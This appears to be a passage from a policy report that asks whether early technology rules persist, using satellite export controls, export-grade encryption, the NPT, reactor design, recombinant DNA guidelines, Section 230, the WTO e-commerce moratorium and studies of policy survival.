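| Air Force Research Laboratory | Manufacturing revenue, commercial and government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% (1999–2001), 42% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% (1999–2001), 65% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% (1999–2001), 62% (2002–06) |
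| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999, starting year not stated) | 50% (end year not stated) |
| Hoffner | Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05), 69% (2013) |

The best-known figures, 63 and 41 per cent, are American shares of satellite manufacturing revenue. Lind and Mastanduno present them as a fall between 1998 and 2005, while Hoffner presents them as averages for 1996–98 and 2002–05. Both cite the Air Force study, whose section on market share gives 42 per cent for 2002–06, a trivial difference. It matters more that the revenue includes government satellites, because a change in any large country's defence or science budget can alter the American share.

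Counting launches produces higher American shares, partly because US companies supplied most of the small satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar networks in the late 1990s. If satellites in lower orbits are excluded, the fall is only ten points, from 72 to 62 per cent. The Air Force Research Laboratory considers geostationary satellites a better measure of competitiveness because they require so much money and technology. The fall from 83 to 50 per cent is the largest and the hardest to check, because The Space Review gives neither the first year of its average nor the year of the lower figure. Some writers use similar, rounder figures, "about 80 to 50 per cent", but these add no independent evidence because they come without years or a denominator.

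Part of the fall came too early for the rule to have caused it. Manufacturers record a satellite's revenue in the year it is launched, typically two or three years after the customer orders it. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before the rule changed. Yet the American share of revenue in those years was already eleven points lower, about half the total fall. The same delay makes the earlier baseline misleading. According to Hoffner, many of the satellites behind the 63 per cent share were ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still controlled satellite exports.

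The telecoms slump explains some of the rest. Among American companies, Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled its planned network, so US manufacturers lost the customers that had inflated their share. But the slump cannot explain everything, because world manufacturing revenue barely changed. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it was about $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98 and $10.2 billion in 2002–06, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. Revenue elsewhere must therefore have risen from just under $4 billion to about $6 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Foreign manufacturers were growing, though some of the money may have come from their own governments.

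Consolidation among European firms is a weaker explanation for Europe's gains. The Space Review reports that the French company Alcatel doubled its market share, from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. It did not combine its space business with that of Italy's Finmeccanica until 2005. A merger of two European firms also does not immediately change Europe's total share, which rose from 9 per cent of commercial communications satellites launched in 1994–98 to 23 per cent in 2002–06. Larger firms may have competed better later. The French state also owned part of Alcatel, and according to the essay, national purchasing policies may have mattered as well as American rules.

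Individual orders are more direct evidence of the rule's effect. An essay in The Space Review found that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since 1999, and that European and Israeli suppliers had won at least six Chinese orders. In 2003, Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, chose the European manufacturer Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada, tired of the paperwork, also chose Astrium. The essay estimates the total American loss at $2.5–6.0 billion, based partly on conversations with satellite executives.

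The Air Force study surveyed 202 American space businesses, and companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006. The State Department had refused fewer than one per cent of applications, and the companies mostly blamed long processing times. Hoffner puts the loss at 17 per cent of foreign sales but only about one per cent of total space revenue. The loss figures are estimates by firms that wanted looser rules, and foreign buyers were not asked why they had bought elsewhere.

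Hoffner's best evidence against a lasting loss is that the American share of revenue recovered while satellites were still on the munitions list. By 2009 it was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69 per cent. He accepts that the share might have been higher under looser rules, and a few expensive launches can distort a single year's figure. Even so, it is hard to argue that the rule locked in a European advantage if that advantage shrank while the rule was in force.

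### The "ITAR-free" satellite

In 2002 Alcatel began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, meant to contain no American parts so that the buyer needed no permission from Washington. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Some American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed European firms to find suppliers outside the United States. A redesign replaced American components with French ones in one European star tracker, an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars.

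Hoffner writes that Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free satellite line by 2013. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of controlled American parts. Some American suppliers, including Aeroflex in New York, had failed to obtain licences.

Parts suppliers may have suffered longer. Satellite makers' revenue does not show who made the components, and the Air Force study found that export rules weighed more heavily on smaller firms further down the supply chain. In a later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (reproduced in Hoffner), 257 companies said the rules had led foreign organisations to avoid American products or design them out of their systems. A European firm that has developed and tested its own component has little reason to return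 to an American one when the licence becomes easier to get. A lasting effect is therefore plausible, but a survey of American companies cannot establish its size.

### What the two departments concluded

In their 2012 report the Departments of Defense and State agreed with much of the industry's case. They found that communications satellites without classified components, less capable remote-sensing satellites and related parts were not critical to national security, and that foreign suppliers already offered equivalents. They concluded that keeping these goods on the munitions list put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while providing "no noticeable benefit to national security". They also found that uncertainty over licences had encouraged other countries to develop ITAR-free satellites. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner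 countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without further conditions and rejected or returned 0.3 per cent.

The Departments of Defense and State still wanted to keep controls, however, because a country with little experience in space could use even ordinary commercial satellites for basic military communications or for jamming. The report therefore recommended moving the goods to the Commerce Department's list, with easier terms for allies and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. A presumption of denial means that officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need an American licence to go to China, and would probably not get one.

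Congress restored the president's authority in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and the transfer took effect in November 2014. The industry association AIA (2017) complained that the reform had fallen short and taken too long. Hoffner argues that keeping the ban on China made the change politically possible, because it removed the main risk Congress saw in looser rules. The ban also kept American satellites out of the main market for the ITAR-free models.

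Only part of the rule outlasted its reason. Continuing concern about Chinese missiles is enough to explain why the restrictions on China survived. The restrictions on allies had little to do with the original offence, yet they lasted fifteen years because Congress had written them into law. The transfers of 1996, 1999 and 2014 show that the policy could be reversed, but the last reversal took much longer than the others.

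The rule's effect on China is less clear than its effect on American sales. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* concludes that satellite controls could delay a rival but not stop it permanently, and that they became less effective as the technology became widely available. They worked best while production was concentrated in a few places. Pollpeter (2023) attributes China's progress in space and missiles to Russian help and, within China, to long-term planning, ample funding and better recruitment. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China’s Space Industry?* (2026) reports that by June 2026 China had a robust space industry that was closing the innovation gap with the United States. This evidence is consistent with a delay that has since ended, but it isn't enough to measure any such delay. It also doesn't settle whether China would have built its own satellites without the controls, though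 its military ambitions suggest that it would have.

### Weak encryption after the rule had gone

The munitions list also covered encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit in its length doubles the number of values an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many, and a 128-bit key has too many for anyone to search through.

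In the early 1990s the American government made it easy to export mass-market software with 40-bit encryption keys and difficult to export anything much stronger, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. A separate limit of 512 bits applied to the keys that two computers use to agree on a secret at the start of a connection. These keys depend on different mathematics and must be much longer to give the same protection.

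Netscape, whose browser brought encrypted web pages to the general public, offered a version with strong encryption in the United States and a weaker one abroad. Both versions had to work with the same websites, so the designers of the web's encryption protocol included weak "export" modes. Each connection began with the browser and the website's server choosing a mode that both supported. In this case, the need for compatibility reinforced the export rule, because a website that wanted foreign visitors had to accept weak encryption.

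The limits did not last long. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit Netscape key in about eight days, using spare time on ordinary computers. American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell stronger products. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed 56-bit exports by firms that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition two years later. In January 2000 it began allowing firms to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries, after a technical review. The Wassenaar states agreed in December 1998 to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but removed the limit two years later. Some American reporting and review requirements remain.

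CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* describes encryption, like satellites, as a technology in which the United States gave up a chance to lead without affecting its opponents' capabilities. It says foreign manufacturers advertised both kinds of product as free of American controls. They may well have won some encryption customers, but there is little sign of a lasting loss of American leadership. American companies went on to supply most of the world's browsers and desktop operating systems, and their success helped spread the weakened encryption modes made for export.

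After 2000 hardly anyone needed those modes, but programmers and website operators often left them in place because a few old browsers might still use them, removing working code carried some risk, and an unused option seemed harmless. In 2015 researchers published two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that let an attacker who could intercept a connection interfere with its opening negotiation, so that a browser and a server that both supported strong encryption used an export-strength key instead. By then, breaking a 512-bit key of the kind FREAK exploited took hours and about $100 of rented computing. FREAK depended on errors in particular software, including widely used browsers, while Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol itself. When FREAK became public, more than a third of web servers with trusted certificates still accepted the weak mode.

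Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an effect that outlasted both a rule and the reason for it. It is also the easiest case in which to judge what would have happened without the rule. Designers added the weak modes to satisfy American export law and put the word "export" in their names, which distinguishes them from the obsolete options found in all old software. The government could repeal its limits with a single regulation, but removing the weak modes took separate action by browser makers and a very large number of website operators, most of whom did not know there was a problem.

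Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999, which showed that keys of that length could be broken. But until 2015 few people realised that an attacker could force modern software to use such keys, and it is unknown how often anyone did so before then. Once the problem was known, it was easy to fix. Browser makers issued corrections within weeks, and operators could turn off the export modes by changing a setting. The modes had persisted through neglect, which falls well short of lock-in. Their persistence may even count as third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind, of which Liebowitz and Margolis knew no proven example.

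## What do nuclear, biotechnology and internet rules show about norms set early?

Early decisions can also create lasting norms. Writers on AI often take their examples of successful early norms from nuclear energy, genetic engineering and the internet. For instance, *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) uses genetic engineering and the internet to argue that targeted, flexible rules help a new industry grow. But governments soon dropped or rewrote many early rules in these fields, and those rules get less attention.

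### Sharing nuclear technology, then restricting it

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments share nuclear technology for civilian use, under a new international agency. The policy became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress changed American law in 1954 to allow such cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The United States and other suppliers then helped many countries build research reactors and train nuclear scientists, usually in return for a promise to use the technology peacefully.

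The promise to use shared nuclear technology peacefully was sometimes weak. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India called the test peaceful. The main supplier countries responded with common export guidelines, and the US Congress tightened American export conditions in 1978. Countries kept sharing civilian nuclear technology, but on much stricter terms than in the 1950s.

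The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It allowed the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons but required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. France and China did not join until 1992.

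At first the inspectors concentrated on sites and material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member from the start, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The wording of the ban has not changed since 1968.

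Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. The treaty has been less successful in getting its nuclear-armed members to keep their promise to disarm. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

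### Kennedy's forecast

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban after years of failed talks in Geneva (*The President's News Conference*). Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without a ban there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "instead of four" (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*), and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Realtime1960s, a website of news from the period).

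By 1970 five countries openly had nuclear weapons, and Israel probably had them too. Today nine countries have them. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s.

The NPT should not get credit for the whole difference between nine nuclear states and twenty, because Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline. It assumed the test-ban talks would fail, but he got a partial ban within five months, long before the NPT. He also wanted public support for a ban, which gave him a reason to emphasise the danger. And a country that could build a bomb by 1975 might never have decided to, even without the treaty.

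Statistical studies try to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by comparing members with non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen such studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The comparison is difficult mainly because governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted one but signed under pressure from allies, or for the civilian technology, and then found that inspections made a weapons programme too risky. Still others signed under one leader and regretted it under the next. The treaty restrained only governments that wanted a bomb, and researchers cannot easily identify them because every member has reason to claim it never wanted one.

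Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. By their estimate, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the data would not capture a secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden factors would have to be very large to reverse their result, but smaller ones could still make the treaty look more effective than it was.

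American alliances are the most serious rival explanation. West Germany and Japan could both have built nuclear weapons, but they had an American promise of protection. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and gave it up under American pressure. Taiwan pursued a bomb even though it had already ratified the NPT, and the United States stopped it, with some help from what inspectors had found. Alliances explain much less about neutral Sweden, but the treaty does not explain much there either, because Sweden dropped its weapons plans in the 1960s, before it joined the NPT.

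Cost also matters, since a country needs expensive plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Yet Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while they were poor, and the knowledge needed to build one has become easier to find since 1963. The treaty itself adds to the cost, because a member that wants a bomb must hide its work from inspectors and risk sanctions. The Quincy Institute, another Washington think tank, argues that efforts to stop proliferation are more likely to succeed when the superpowers cooperate, as Washington and Moscow did in writing the NPT.

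The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons, though American security guarantees and threats were responsible for much of the reduction. How much each contributed is unknown and may be impossible to determine.

### Why most reactors use ordinary water

Early nuclear policy also influenced which reactors the world built. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light-water reactors dominate the market largely because the US Navy chose them first. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, while Britain and France used graphite and gas. These rival designs could run on natural uranium, but light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States already produced for its weapons.

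Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor small enough for a submarine. He chose pressurised water, a type of light-water design, for the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show that America led in peaceful uses of nuclear energy, it turned to Rickover's team and its design. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The United States then offered European buyers loans, technical help and a supply of enriched uranium. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold American utilities complete plants at fixed prices. Both firms lost heavily on these sales, but the orders gave them experience and made light water look like the safe choice. France gave up its own gas-and-graphite design for light water in 1969.

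The sequence Cowan describes resembles Arthur's model, except that a government and two large companies promoted the early leader. Light water's head start is well documented, but his claim that it was the inferior technology is much harder to establish because, as with steam cars, the losing designs never received comparable investment. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors suffered long delays and high costs, which gives little reason to think the world missed a better option. Soviet engineers, who did not depend on American loans or fuel, also built pressurised-water reactors for submarines and then for power stations. The design may have had advantages, or submarines may have given it a head start in both countries.

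Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada and India kept building heavy-water reactors, but light-water designs still account for more than four-fifths of the world's operating power reactors. The early American choice of light water set a technical standard that has lasted seventy years. The American commercial lead ended sooner, as France, Russia, South Korea and China all learned to build light-water reactors and Russia became the leading exporter.

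### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA, and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

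The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For some experiments they also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and they prohibited several other kinds of experiment. Institutions had to comply to keep their grants, but private companies did not have to comply.

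The NIH substantially relaxed the strict rules from January 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only modest precautions. It did so partly because of new evidence. In a test the NIH had arranged, DNA from a mouse virus proved far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus was on its own. Scientists also complained about delays, and companies had begun to see a market. The historian Susan Wright gave considerable weight to those commercial interests in *Molecular Politics* (1994). Even without them, the evidence on risk would have justified some relaxation, but it doesn't explain why the rules were relaxed so quickly.

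Local oversight proved more durable. The 1976 guidelines required institutions to set up biosafety committees, and a later revision required members from outside the institution. These committees still review experiments, now including those with synthetic genetic material. They were fairly cheap for a university to run, and the NIH could hardly have examined every experiment itself. The NIH could also punish violations. The medical researcher Martin Cline lost some of his federal funding after he tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980.

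Kulothungan and colleagues present Asilomar as successful self-regulation. They write that laboratories worldwide adopted its containment procedures, and that the industry found formal rules easier to comply with because it had already absorbed many good practices. But the NIH issued its guidelines only sixteen months after the meeting, when the recombinant DNA industry barely existed. Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded that same spring. Scientists wrote the first draft of the norm, but the NIH, a government agency that could withhold funding, did a great deal to spread it.

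The guidelines were also easy to revise. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so the NIH remained free to loosen its rules as evidence came in. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, they might well have lasted longer, as the satellite rule did, and done more damage. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) describes a similar choice between adaptive and enduring regulation. Firms want stable rules so they can plan, but rules that are too stable may become obsolete.

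### Section 230 and the American framework

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, proposed removing this penalty for moderation, and their proposal became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service keeps this protection if it removes material in good faith.

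The act was better known at the time for making it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions in June 1997, sixteen months after the act became law. Section 230 survived, and later that year a federal appeals court read it broadly enough to protect a service even after someone had told the service that a post was defamatory. Congress made the largest exception to Section 230 in 2018, for sex trafficking. Despite many proposals to repeal or rewrite the section, its central protection was still law in 2025.

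Like many writers, Kulothungan and colleagues credit this light-touch approach with much of the internet's growth. They also connect it with the rise of the social media giants and later problems of market concentration and content moderation. It is hard to tell how much of the growth Section 230 caused, because American companies also had a large home market and plenty of investors. The rule's survival is easier to explain, because companies built their services around it and a website with millions of users would face enormous costs if each post could lead to a lawsuit.

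In 2000 the European Union gave hosting services narrower protection than American law did. Services lose that protection if they know about illegal content and fail to remove it promptly. American platforms operated under both systems, so a durable national law can support a global industry without becoming a global norm.

The Clinton administration set out its wider approach in July 1997 in a non-binding policy statement, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It wanted the private sector to lead and governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions, and it proposed that the internet remain free of tariffs. Companies and technical experts still have a leading role in managing internet addresses. The framework preferred self-regulation on privacy, but Europe, and later California and other American states, adopted detailed laws. The tariff proposal became an international commitment within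 a year.

### The "temporary" moratorium

On 20 May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to "continue their current practice" of charging no customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. The commitment needed regular renewal, and *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026) reports that members renewed it eleven times in 27 years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that it was soft law, so a member could not bring a WTO dispute against another simply for breaking it.

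The WTO's moratorium on digital tariffs lapsed twice, after ministerial conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other matters. Members later restored it without much argument. It cost governments little revenue while few products crossed borders digitally. As films, music and software moved online, governments lost the duties they had collected on discs and books, and some wanted the option of taxing newer digital imports too. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026) cites a UN estimate that developing countries potentially lost $10 billion in tariff revenue in 2017. According to an OECD study, value added tax or similar taxes on imported digital services could largely make up for the loss.

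WTO members had also never defined "electronic transmissions". When someone downloads a film from abroad, the moratorium might cover only the signal that carries it or also the film itself, which accounts for nearly all the value. Indonesia took the narrow view and in 2018 created a tariff category for digital goods, but it set the rate at zero. No member has charged such a duty. Jose thinks practical difficulties probably did more than the moratorium to prevent duties, since customs officials would have to decide what a download is worth, where it originated and when it entered the country.

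In 2022 India, South Africa and several others threatened to block renewal of the moratorium, and members added an expiry date. At the next conference, in 2024, they agreed that it would end by 31 March 2026. When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, that March, they could not agree on how long to extend it. The United States wanted to continue until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye preferred the usual two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American side, blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a text that 164 members had accepted. In Jose's account, both sides thought they were offering a compromise. The conference chair said "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

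The moratorium expired even though the last disagreement was over how long to extend it. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council also ended its early October meeting without a decision, according to *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026).

Smaller groups have kept the commitment among themselves. In March 2026, 67 WTO members announced interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which includes a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. A separate group of 23 agreed not to charge one another these duties from 8 May. Both agreements cover the content of a transmission as well as the signal, which is more than some members thought they had accepted in 1998. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports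 that the larger agreement's legal status is in dispute. The United States has also sought permanent bans in bilateral deals, sometimes by threatening higher tariffs on other goods.

In July 2026 Ambey saw little sign of governments rushing to introduce duties. That fits Jose's view that the practical obstacles matter more than the rule, though four months is too short to tell. A government that wants to charge duties would first have to design a way to collect them.

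### Which features made a norm durable?

| Norm | How others can detect a breach | Who benefits | Cost of complying | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT ban on new nuclear states | IAEA inspections | Nuclear powers, and states that fear a neighbour's bomb | Low for states that do not want a bomb, high for those that do | Israel, India and Pakistan |
| US recombinant DNA guidelines | Local committees and reports to the NIH | Researchers, who avoided stricter laws | High in 1976, much lower after 1979 | Private companies, at least formally |
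| Section 230 | Courts hear each case | Online services | Low for services, higher for people whom posts harm | Countries with narrower protection |
| WTO moratorium | A duty would be public | Exporters and users of digital products | Low in 1998, higher as trade moved online | No WTO member until 2026 |

Verification matters most when a breach is easy to hide and dangerous to others. Without inspections, a government that gave up nuclear weapons would have to trust rivals that might be building them in secret. Iraq's programme showed that inspections could fail, but member states responded by strengthening them. Inspectors aren't needed to detect a tariff on downloads, because the importers who paid it would complain. Schiff notes that monitoring is often thought ineffective without incentives or punishments, and that both can be expensive. The NIH had an unusually simple penalty available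 because it controlled grants.

Who benefits from a norm appears to matter in all these cases, and that can change. India long opposed the WTO moratorium. By 2025 it was one of the five largest exporters of digitally delivered services, with sales of $328 billion, and in Yaoundé it supported an extension to 2030, on condition that members linked it to talks on intellectual property. Ambey suggests that the change in India's trade may explain its new position. If so, an industry's growth can win a norm new supporters even as it makes the norm more expensive for other countries.

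Norms that are easy to follow are more likely to survive, but their effect is harder to see. Sweden complied with the NPT easily because it had already decided against a bomb, and WTO members complied with the moratorium easily because few of them had a practical way to charge the duties. Both rules lasted partly because compliance was easy, so their survival is weak evidence that they changed behaviour.

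A security rule can fail when a country's rival stays outside it. Pakistan would not join the NPT unless India did, and both now have nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil had also stayed out, and their nuclear programmes had raised suspicion, but in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and both had joined by 1998. Countries outside a rule such as Section 230 do it less harm, because American websites keep their protection at home whatever European courts decide. A few famous cases like these can suggest which features matter, but they are not enough to rank them by importance.

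The procedure for renewal may matter as much as any of these features. The NPT was also temporary at first, with a 25-year term that a majority of its members could extend, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Three consecutive review conferences have since failed, in 2015, 2022 and 2026. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames the latest deadlock on Iran, and *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes members as still divided that November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think the treaty has lost some legitimacy, but it remains in force because no member has to vote to keep it. The WTO moratorium needed a new consensus for each extension, and it ended because members disagreed over whether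 to extend it for two years or nearly five.

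## How strong is the evidence that early policies persist?

Famous cases such as satellites, encryption and nuclear treaties are a poor guide to how often policies last. Researchers need to count policies systematically, including forgotten ones. They have done this for American ballot measures, federal agencies, acts of Congress and international organisations, with very different results. Most of the state policies in one study were still in place a century later, while most of the federal agencies in another had disappeared within about fifty years.

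### Measures that barely passed

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he estimates that passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later.

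Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which is usually 50 per cent. Comparing all measures would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. A measure that wins 50.4 per cent of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.6 per cent, and rain on polling day might have changed either result. If far more of the narrow winners than of the narrow losers are in force decades later, the most likely reason is that they passed.

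After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, as were just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed, mostly because they passed within the first few years or decades after their defeat. Counting only surviving laws would therefore overstate the effect of the original vote, since about half of them would probably have come into force anyway. Rejection was also less durable than adoption, which matters for governments that decide not to regulate yet.

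*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applies the same method to a narrower subject, municipal votes on paying to preserve open land. The data cover 1,640 votes in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. For every hundred municipalities, those that narrowly rejected their first proposal later held about 50 more votes than those that narrowly accepted theirs, and passed about 28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. These figures may not apply to other subjects, because advocates of preserving open land have an obvious reason to try again after a defeat, and a town that has already approved a proposal has less need for another.

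Freitas-Groff's explanation for why policies persist fits poorly with using his work as evidence of lock-in. He found no sign that policies build their own support over time, as increasing returns would predict, or that voters change their minds once a policy is in place. His data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention after the vote. Many old state laws thus survive through inattention, like the weak encryption modes that website operators left switched on, and may be just as easy to remove.

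Freitas-Groff found somewhat less persistence among policies that attracted more public interest. Export controls on AI chips attract a lot of interest from exporters, foreign governments and each new administration. An agency can also rewrite its rules without asking voters or Congress, as the short life of the AI Diffusion Framework showed. Both facts suggest that such rules are less durable than state ballot measures. But Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums, so the result is not limited to American ballots. In Congress, though, defeated proposals often passed later in a weaker form. Nobody can apply his method directly to most agency rules, because there is no vote count to show which ones narrowly passed.

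The study also measures whether a policy is in operation, and a policy can stay in operation long after it has stopped mattering. Freitas-Groff suggests that changes in technology may end a policy's usefulness before politics ends the policy. His results are good evidence that policies in general persist, but he doesn't compare the first rules for a new technology with later ones, so the results don't show that early policies are especially likely to persist.

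### Agencies, laws and organisations that ended

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of 421 American government agencies had ended, which supported a common belief that agencies last for ever. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) showed that Kaufman's sample favoured survivors. He had looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and those that existed in 1973, so one founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 could not appear. Lewis listed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 per cent had ended by 1997. The eventual figure must be higher, since an agency founded in 1990 had only seven years to end.

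Political turnover was one of the main causes. Opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation try to abolish it when they win power, so according to Lewis, designing an agency to resist them is less valuable than it seems. That counts against Moe's argument that designers can put an agency beyond their opponents' reach. But an agency's work often continues after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis's figure of 62 per cent therefore overestimates how often the policies themselves ended.

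International organisations last longer on the whole, though many are short-lived. Of 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015, after an average of 23 years. Another organisation succeeded 61 of them. Only four ended because a founding treaty expired, but most founding treaties had no expiry date, so this is weak evidence of how well such dates work. Technical organisations were more likely to merge or have a successor, while security organisations tended to disappear without a replacement.

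*What Kills International Organizations?* finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of these organisations' collapse. Losing one powerful member seems less dangerous. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of collapse rises with the share of members that leave, but that organisations tend to survive the loss of a dominant regional power, and many of those powers later return.

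Formal survival can also hide inactivity. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52 per cent as functioning, 10 per cent as essentially dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which still exist but are not truly active. Treating every surviving organisation as durable would give a rate of about 90 per cent, which is too high because it includes the zombies.

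Acts of Congress are hard to repeal. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes a study he did with his fellow political scientist Nate Birkhead of every bill introduced over sixty years. They found that repeals were the least likely type of bill to become law. The sponsor of a new law can add provisions to win votes, but a repeal can only restore the situation before the law. The party that passed the law also has a reputation to defend. Repeals succeeded mostly when a united party had returned to power after a long absence. Ragusa found little evidence that legislators repealed laws because the laws had failed.

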